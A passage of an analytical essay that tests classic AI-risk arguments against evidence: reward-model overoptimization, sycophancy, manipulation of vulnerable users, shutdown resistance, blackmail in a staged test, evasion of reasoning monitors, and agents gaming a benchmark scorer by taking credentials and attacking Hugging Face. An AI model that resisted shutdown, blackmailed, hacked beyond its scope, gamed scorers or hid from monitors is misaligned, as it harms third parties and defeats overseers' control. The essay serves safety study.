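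According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both changes make good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. METR had already raised this problem in June. It took some comfort in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less.

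This reasoning would let no behaviour count in a model's favour if bad behaviour were taken to show that the model is misaligned and good behaviour that it has learned to hide. METR avoids this problem by naming evidence that would help. It wants to know whether training is making models better behaved or only better at escaping the monitors. It says that outsiders can't learn this from tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

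## What happens when signs of human approval are the target

Most requests to a chatbot can't be scored automatically the way a programming task can, so developers train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers. This is much closer than a coding test to Hibbard's 2001 plan for machines to learn from signs that people are happy. It also lets us test the two scenarios about happiness. If the Smiley Tiling argument is right, searching for whatever a trained network scores highly should turn up things that people don't value. If the Dopamine Drip argument is right, a system trained to please people should sometimes do so in ways that are bad for them.

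### Would a good recogniser accept a fake?

In 2006, Hibbard told Yudkowsky that a superintelligence's recogniser would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. In his second reply to Hibbard, on 12 June, Yudkowsky reversed the story of the tanks. Suppose the researchers had wanted to detect cloudy weather, and a slightly different algorithm had learned to detect tanks from the same photographs. They would have called that network stupid too, although it had done what the researchers in the original story wanted.

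Hibbard replied three days later that people already agree about most categories, since otherwise they couldn't understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this consensus, and that people clearly agree a molecular smiley face is not a human. He allowed for ambiguous cases and didn't claim his design was certain to be safe. He thought "more likely" was about as good as anyone could get.

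This is a better argument than his charge of contradiction because he explains where the missing information would come from. But people have only expressed their consensus about things they have seen or thought of. In 2006 neither man had much evidence on the factual question of whether a learner would extend that consensus correctly to objects nobody has seen.

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a network good at naming objects in photographs would label with high confidence. Their program made random changes to a set of images, kept the changes that raised the network's confidence, and repeated this many times. Some of the resulting images looked like television static, and others looked like abstract patterns. The network labelled some of these images as a cheetah, a starfish or another familiar object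 with more than 99% confidence.

The researchers then tried to fix this by adding the fooling images to the training data under a separate label and searching again. With a network that read handwritten digits, they kept finding new fooling images however often they repeated this. Retraining helped far more with the network for photographs, where the network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from about 88% to about 12%.

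So engineers can train a network to reject a particular fake, as Hibbard said, but a network that is highly accurate on real photographs can still accept nonsense, as Yudkowsky said. The researchers found the nonsense images by using a separate program to search for them. A recogniser that only labels images from a camera may never encounter one, but a machine that tries to maximise the recogniser's score is doing the same kind of search as that program.

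Recognisers have improved since, but not enough to settle the question. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied a related weakness, in which an attacker changes each pixel of a real image very slightly. Their best network labelled about 74% of a standard set of small images correctly under attack. They estimated that people would get about 90% right, partly because some of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object. These images are harder to defend against in one way, because they start from real photographs, but the attacker has much less freedom than someone who can build any object.

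### The quarrel over generated faces

The argument about smiling faces resumed in 2022. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) listed gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. One gap concerns the claim that human values are fragile, so that leaving out a single component ruins the result. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, pointed out that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet programs that learn to generate faces don't usually leave out the nose. Perhaps a system could learn human values equally well.

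Soares replied that he would be impressed when the image that a system rates as the most face-like possible looked human. Several commenters thought he had misunderstood how face generators work. The best-known kind trains two networks together, one to make images and the other to judge whether they are real. One commenter gave the image-making network its most typical input and got an ordinary face.

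Others answered that the most typical face isn't the highest-scoring face. Somebody who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable one, and needs a judge that recognises quality even in essays unlike any it has seen. Another commenter predicted, without having tried it, that the images would become strange if the judging network stopped learning while the network making the images continued. During normal training, the judge learns to reject each new trick. Developers who keep training a model against old human ratings without collecting new ones are, in effect, using a judge that has stopped learning.

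One of Grace's supporters doubted that safety requires a judge that can withstand unlimited search. Another suggestion was that an image designed to excite a person's own face-detecting brain cells as much as possible would probably look bizarre, and that cartoon faces may already be mild examples. If so, even a perfect copy of human judgement would be unsafe to maximise.

The two sides were describing different kinds of system. Grace's analogy is good evidence that systems can learn to produce typical examples of something complicated, and therefore that a system that imitates good behaviour need not leave out anything important. It provides little evidence about a system that searches for the highest score.

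The commenters also disagreed about Hibbard. Some repeated Bensinger's reply about the genie. One objected that this reply doesn't address Hibbard's plan, which depends on the quality of the recogniser that engineers train at the start. A critic of the plan replied that even a learner that predicted the labels as accurately as possible would learn the labellers' mistakes, because the labels record what looked like happiness to them. A machine that maximised the learner's score would then get good at looking right to people.

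### How ratings become a reward

Developers of language models use a recogniser of this kind, called a reward model. They ask people which answer they prefer in pairs of answers to the same request, then train a network to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual formula, if answer A scores s points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is about 73% for a one-point lead and about 88% for a two-point lead.

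The developers can use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They can also leave the model unchanged and use best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers to each request and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n is a simple example of a wide search for the best-scoring option, and raising n widens the search.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the search gets wider. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, selected answers by the smaller models' scores, and checked how the gold model scored the selected answers.

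To compare different amounts of selection, they used KL divergence, which measures how far the new system's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. It takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, then averages this over the answers the new system gives. If every answer the new system gives is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

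### A curve that rises and then falls

For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the results:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is true quality, measured here by the gold model's average score, set so that the starting model scores 0. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α is how fast quality improves at the start, and β is how fast further selection reduces the improvement. Both depend on the reward model, including its size and how much data it was trained on.

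Written out, R is αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero when d = α/2β, so quality peaks there at a value of α²/4β. At twice that distance, d = α/β, the whole improvement has gone. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at a distance of 2:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True quality R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
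| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think every row was an improvement. In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the damage builds slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000, so it correctly predicted results they had not yet seen. The last row of the table is far outside the range they tested.

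If the proxy were true quality plus random noise, with both following bell curves of equal spread, average quality would not have fallen. An answer that scored 4 points above average would be about 2 points better than average in reality, and one that scored 8 points above would be about 4 points better. The top-scoring answers would be worse than their scores suggested, but a higher score would still mean a better answer on average. Because quality fell, the reward models must have made some other kind of error, such as overrating a type of answer that becomes common only under heavy selection. This supports the claim that a wide search can make the result worse, not just less good than it appears.

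One result goes against the stories, though. When the researchers used a language model five times as large with the same reward model, it gained less from the training, but quality peaked at almost the same distance for both, so the larger model didn't go wrong any sooner. If more capable systems always exploited a bad measure more thoroughly, the larger model should have done worse. Both models were small by current standards and neither could plan, so this is only mild evidence about the machines in the stories.

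Reinforcement learning also produced a rise and a fall, but over much greater distances and with a different formula, d(α − β ln d). The same pattern appears in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. The models exploited length, among other features. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The problem therefore comes from learning a limited set of preferences and optimizing hard for them, whether or not a separate network computes the score.

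All these experiments use one model to judge another. The gold model has faults of its own, and it can't be harmed, flattered or addicted. We need other evidence to learn what happens when the approval comes from people.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

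OpenAI published its explanation in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (sycophancy is the usual term for this kind of flattery). The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations may have made the flattery worse.

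OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new version looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to release it. The argument about proxies would predict the good trial results, because the model had been trained to win users' approval and the trial used much the same measure.

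The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shouldn't get all the blame, because OpenAI described a combination of changes and didn't publish an experiment that separated them. But other evidence shows that people's ratings do reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers as better, so a developer who trained on those ratings would be training the model to flatter.

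### Training on feedback from vulnerable users

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested a more extreme version in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models learned harmful ways to get good ratings. For example, when a booking system failed, a model might tell the user that the booking had gone through. In one conversation, a model told a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week.

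This is about as close as any experiment has come to the Dopamine Drip, and it even involved a drug. But the addict was a program, and the researchers had designed some users to reward bad advice. The result shows what training can produce under those conditions, but not how often real users would reward such advice.

A second finding shows how testing could miss the problem. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. If a tester reads 50 conversations chosen at random, there is about a 36% chance that none involves a vulnerable user. Even if one does, the tester may put the bad answer down to chance. The models had learned something like a rule for whom to deceive, although nobody had written one and vulnerability was not an explicit part of the reward.

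The researchers tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data. Both helped in some cases, but sometimes the models learned subtler manipulation instead. Any plan like Loosemore's checking code has this weakness, at least if the system keeps learning. If the checker catches only obvious manipulation, subtler manipulation becomes the best way to get a high rating.

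### Limits on how far training may move a model

Developers usually try to prevent these failures by limiting how far training can move a model. They either subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting model, or stop training when the divergence reaches a fixed limit. The starting model learned from human text and mostly behaves normally, so a model that stays close to it should mostly behave normally too.

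In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the model from moving as far along the curve, but it didn't make the answers measurably better at any given distance. They warned that this result might depend on the details of their training. If it holds generally, the penalty is useful only to developers who know roughly where the peak is.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the right divergence budget, K, depends on M, the number of comparisons people have made. In their mathematical model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either K or ln M, whichever is smaller. A budget much below ln M leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a budget much above it lets training exploit the reward model's errors. In tests with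 a gold model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and proxies of up to 4 billion, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly. A hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises ln M from about 8.0 to 12.6 and increases the achievable improvement by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that a budget K then limits the improvement to σ√(2K), and the same proof limits the average loss to σ√(2K). With a budget of 8, the average loss can't exceed four standard deviations. This limit would be reassuring if the worst answers were only somewhat worse than the rest, but it doesn't cover a system whose rare actions include something like deleting a hospital's records,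 because a bell curve doesn't describe harms that are both rare and enormous.

Whether the penalty works at all also depends on extremes, in this case on how rare very large errors in the reward are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers two cases. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of real value. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but much less so, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

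An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model produces a meaningless answer once in a trillion attempts, and the reward model overrates it by a million points. Training then raises its frequency to one in a thousand. The average reward rises by 1,000 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02, because 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before. Now suppose instead that errors are light-tailed, with the chance of an error larger than x equal to e^(−x). An answer overrated by 1,000 points is then so improbable that raising its frequency to one in a thousand produces a divergence of about 1, and the average reward rises by only one point. A KL penalty can easily prevent this change, but it hardly affects the one in the first case.

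Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of existing reward models as well as they could and found them consistent with light tails. They noted that heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world, so later sources of reward might behave differently. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the theoretical result, in which the policy is no better than the starting model but not necessarily worse. This could lead to something like the drip only if the overrated answers were harmful.

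The penalty also protects fairly well against strange behaviour, such as the language model's equivalent of a molecular smiley face, but poorly against familiar faults, such as telling people what they want to hear. If the starting model already flatters people in one answer in five, a model that always flatters them has a divergence of only ln 5, or about 1.6, which is below the peak in the table above. Turning a one-in-a-trillion answer into the usual answer would take a divergence of about 28.

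### Where the likeness to the scenarios ends

The machine in the Smiley Tiling keeps its recogniser and searches the world for whatever scores best. After training, a chatbot trained on approval usually doesn't consult the reward model when it answers a user, and a thumbs-up doesn't affect it until the developers use that rating in a later round of training. The wide search takes place in the training program, among pieces of text. Users meet the habits that this search strengthened, as in Turner's account of reward.

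The chatbot also has to get its approval from living people, who can close the chat. It can't manufacture pleased users the way the machine in the Smiley Tiling manufactures smiles. GPT-4o had no way to stop OpenAI from withdrawing its update either, and OpenAI did so within days because people complained about the blatant flattery. A model that manipulated one user in fifty and treated the rest well might have stayed in use much longer.

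The real cases are harder than the story in one respect. Loosemore expected any sensible machine to treat people's protests as evidence of a mistake, but the people who liked the flattering answers rated them highly and didn't protest. If the machine had asked whether they objected, most would have said no.

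## Whether AI systems resist shutdown and take resources

Evidence about flattery is barely relevant to Omohundro's chess robot, because the danger comes from how the robot pursues its goal, not from the goal itself. Omohundro predicted that, without precautions, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines, copy itself and take resources. The evidence on these predictions comes partly from staged tests with nothing real at stake, and partly from the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test attacked real companies' computers.

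### Switching off a model in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown experiments in 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the published version, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

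OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the researchers had asked for the answers and given the models no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt the work. When the user's message told the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate dropped to 2% only when they wrote that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

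Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. Palisade tested the instruction both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Thorstad's figures are for the user's message, so the difference may come from where the instruction was placed, which would mean that placement can matter as much as content.

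A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models simply didn't know which instruction took priority. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. It counted the model as complying only if its next step was to run the command that triggered the shutdown.

| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
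| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that the shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, because a model that stopped to save its work or hand in its answers early also counted as disobedient. Gemini sometimes failed only because it interpreted running no command as the way to accept a shutdown, so the clarified version also explained how to comply. The new wording worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs.

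A perfect score over 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about one time in 20. At that rate, a million sessions would include about 3,000 cases of resistance. The team did not claim that its wording was generally robust, and thought resistance might return in a modified test. In its tests, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than the team's. The team concluded that the test is good evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, but poor evidence that models have a drive to survive.

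One commenter doubted that the original warning was ambiguous, arguing that someone taking a maths quiz wouldn't hide the pen after being told to let go of it if anybody came for it. This is a fair objection to the word "ambiguity". But in 89% of the runs where Gemini disobeyed after the warning, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, and a person who suspected a trick question might hide the pen too.

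The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that the model values its own survival for its own sake, but it is consistent with Omohundro's argument. A model that cares only about the maths problems gains nothing by staying on once they are done, so under his argument, it should resist shutdown only while work remains and comply fully afterwards. Google DeepMind found this pattern before it changed the instructions.

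Another commenter similarly argued that the model does recognise that a shutdown would interfere with its task, but obeys because it gives more weight to explicit instructions. Developers would then have to think of every harmful means and write an instruction against it, which is the same problem as with forbidding explosions in the story of the burning building. A member of the team replied that the test shows only a narrow form of instrumental reasoning, tied to the current task, and not a general tendency to preserve itself that training might instil. The commenter answered that the narrow form is enough, because a system that reasons this way about one task can do so about any task.

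Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. Nobody tested a task in which resisting would do serious harm, nearly all the resistance came from one model once the instruction was in place, and philosophers of science warn against drawing broad conclusions from a single study. He compares a conditional preference to that of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. A preference for finishing the task is far less dangerous if a clear request overrides it, but this protects people only if they notice in time that they should ask.

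### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" gave models a stronger reason to resist shutdown and an opportunity to use blackmail. In the test that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

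*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's account of a study of harmful behaviour in AI models. Models from every major developer in the study did something harmful in at least some runs, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, acts that could lead to a death. Warnings in the prompt did not eliminate this behaviour. Anthropic attributed it to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and wrote that it knew of no such case in real use, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

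The emails contained little except a motive and a means for blackmail. Thrillers often use an affair this way, and language models are trained on many thrillers, so the model may have been continuing a familiar plot. Its deliberate reasoning doesn't rule this out, because a novelist also reasons carefully about what a cornered character would do next. But a model with access to somebody's real email would do the same damage playing a blackmailer as it would with a motive of its own.

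Other criticism comes from Google DeepMind researchers, who found that prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal accounted for most of the scheming in tests like these. According to Fortune (2026), businesses rarely use such wording in their prompts, and the risk that a model would scheme or sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing when the researchers removed it.

That doesn't account for every staged result. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from being shut down. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts had no language about the importance of goals. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model. Omohundro's argument doesn't obviously predict this. A chess robot would protect another robot if that led to more chess,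 but Gemini had no task that depended on the other model's survival, as far as Song's account goes. Loyalty to a partner is, however, a very common theme in human writing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

All these systems were acting in fictional or sealed-off settings. In July 2026, however, agents got out of a test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

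OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 later attacked Hugging Face. That is at most a few per cent of all the agents, but most of the others never came across the messages. Among 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. About 95% of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

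The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken in the way the task requires. The trouble began when agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they could work out the correct answer to any task without doing it. They could have submitted these answers for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check how agents reached their answers. But the agents had read a paper about the benchmark and took it to mean that the scorer would check this.

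So the agents set out to learn how the scorer worked, and hoped that records stored at Hugging Face would contain clues. METR had an AI model go through the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour and tag every motive it found:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
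| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check the tags in detail. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the investigation because most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long. METR warns that this model was often biased in favor of the agents it was reporting on. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

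### Whether the agents knew

The attack had looked more innocent a month before METR's report. OpenAI had said the models were only trying to solve the evaluation problem. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, said the agent hadn't been trying to break things and had behaved rather cautiously. Fortune (2026) concluded that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

The agents' private reasoning contradicts that conclusion. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the break-in was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a sample of transcripts, METR found no agent that had decided the hacking was an intended part of its task. Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did, but one agent refused to take part and another avoided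 restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, asked the other agents for permission, and gave up the idea when one objected that this would be manipulating a person.

Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job, or that they had no way to report it, though they didn't look for one.

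OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the models took actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and adds that they were operating under reduced safeguards. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails around its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. This affects how likely the behaviour is to recur among ordinary users, but has less bearing on Omohundro's claim, which is about what a system does when nobody has taken precautions. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour back more than two months and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

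### Agents that ended their own runs

The way the agents treated their own survival doesn't fit the idea that AI systems resist being shut down. Some of the experiments on the scorer could wreck the run of the agent that tried them, and the organisers looked for volunteers. One agent got permission to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Another hesitated because it had a very large computing budget left and didn't want to waste it. It then reasoned that the scorer would probably fail it anyway, since it had already seen its answer illegitimately: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

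That is the kind of calculation Omohundro attributes to his robot, but with a different result. In an invented example, an agent has a 2% chance of passing if it carries on, while ending its run would produce information that raises the chance of 500 other agents by one percentage point each. An agent that counts only its own pass carries on, but one that counts everybody's ends its run, because it gives up an expected 0.02 passes and gains 5. This is one of the exceptions to self-preservation that Bostrom had allowed for.

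The sums can't be the whole explanation, because several agents wrote about obeying the collective or being fair to it. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might account for this. METR's remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### The British institute's count

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident two weeks later, while running two cybersecurity challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July, staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122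 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The Institute wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts succeeded and that it knew of no harm (quoted in Willison, 2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes another passage of the report, about "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. The count of 17 actions to two isn't enough to rank the models, since it depends on how many runs each model made, and one bad run can contain several actions. Confusion is a more plausible explanation here than at Hugging Face. Out-Law reports that the Institute listed five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they mustn't do on the internet. An agent told to attack something, with an open connection and no list of forbidden targets, has to guess which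 targets are part of the exercise. A human tester would guess that strangers are off limits, and most of the runs stayed within those limits.

### Copies

There is much less evidence that AI systems copy themselves. The Institute's benchmark *RepliBench* (2025) tests whether they could, dividing the job into parts: getting money and computing power, obtaining the file of numbers that makes up a model, starting the model on a new machine, and keeping it running there. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models could rent computers from cloud providers but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

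These results are from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Even so, a model can do well on most of the steps and still often fail at the whole task. If making a copy takes five steps and a model manages each one 80% of the time, it completes all five about a third of the time. If it always manages four steps but never passes the identity check, it never makes a copy. The tests also measured ability, not inclination, because the researchers had asked the models to do these things.

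The agents in the Hugging Face case copied their work rather than themselves. They saved notes so that their work would survive a reset. The agent that had founded the message board was running low on budget when a newcomer arrived with the same task and far more computing time. The founder sent the newcomer a file of everything it had found, and the newcomer went on to direct the work of hundreds of others. For an agent that cares about a result, a successor with its notes and task may be as good as a copy of itself.

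### What they took

Omohundro's last prediction is about resources. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample of 100 were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and the group acquired a good deal of both. The agents took control of a computing environment that a stranger had rented from a cloud company, used it to reach the internet more freely, and later obtained administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal systems. Agents often had no definite plan for using what they took. The one that made the decisive breakthrough at Hugging Face hoped that old records might contain something new, and noted that it could "help broader ecosystem".

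This is the closest real event so far to the chess robot. The agents had an ordinary goal, passing a test, and they took other people's property because it might be useful. But the task limited how much they sought. The agent that directed much of the work was interested in Hugging Face's systems because they might be connected to the programs it had to break, and it seemed to lose interest when the agents found no connection. (METR cautions that its record ends soon afterwards, so the agent may just have run out of budget.) The agents also didn't completely disregard others, since one left the machines running and another vetoed the email. Human safety was hardly at stake, so the case can't show what such agents would do if somebody stood in their way.

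### Four explanations

Confusion about the task explains a lot of the shutdown results. If confusion is the cause, clear instructions should remove the behaviour, and with Gemini and o3 they did. But confusion doesn't explain the Hugging Face case. Although the agents there were badly mistaken about the scorer, they understood the rule that only one method was allowed. The instructions made it clear, and the agents discussed it at length while looking for ways round it.

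Imitation of stories fits the blackmail best, and perhaps also Gemini's loyalty to its colleague. There may be traces of it at Hugging Face, where agents that discovered the messages wrote things like "OH MY GOD!" and spoke of sacrifice. But it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents spent days on the dull mechanics of one scoring program, which is not something novels describe.

The pursuit of a score explains this easily, and 97 out of 100 agents mentioned the scorer. This explanation is compatible with Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals, because passing the test was the goal and the credentials were a means to it. Some writers nevertheless present the two explanations as alternatives.

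It is unclear whether agents have any tendency more general than this. An agent that gathered credentials when no task called for them, or that resisted shutdown after finishing its work, would be evidence of a lasting tendency. The only direct test of that here is Google DeepMind's last experiment. Three models complied every time, but they are now more than a year old. The help that agents gave to strangers with different tasks is harder to classify. It might reflect a wider goal, a habit from training, or a sensible choice by agents that expected help in return.

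### A steady wrong goal, or a hot mess

All four explanations assume that there is a pattern to explain. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal at all, or more like a person who is a hot mess and acts at random. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divide its average squared error into two parts:

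error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is bias² plus variance. For example, three archers can have the same average squared error of 100 but different incoherence. The first always hits 10 cm to the left of the centre, so her bias² is 100 and her incoherence is 0. The second scatters her arrows around the centre with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so her variance is 100 and her incoherence is 1. The third hits 6 cm to the left on average, with a standard deviation of 8 cm, so her error is 36 + 64 and her incoherence is 0.64.

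The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were, even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a toy problem, they trained networks to imitate a program that descends towards a minimum, and making the network larger reduced its bias faster than its variance. Averaging several attempts also reduced the variance, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

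They conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. If they are right, all three scenarios are less likely, because the machines in them follow one plan from a laboratory to the ends of the galaxy.

There are two reasons not to take it quite so far. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while the error falls. If the third archer improves until her bias² is 4 and her variance is 16, her incoherence rises from 0.64 to 0.80, though she is a much better shot. More importantly, Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they judged that the training objective matched what people wanted. They write that when it doesn't match, they would worry about bias coming to dominate as models improve. The drip and smiley-face arguments are about misstated goals, a case their study doesn't settle.

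The measure also compares separate attempts, so it gives little information about behaviour within one. If a system does something it should never do with probability p, its error is p, its bias² is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is 1 − p. In the British tests, p was about 0.08, which makes the unsanctioned behaviour about 92% incoherent. But the Institute described the activity as sustained, and an agent that targets real people in one run out of twelve may do so single-mindedly throughout that run.

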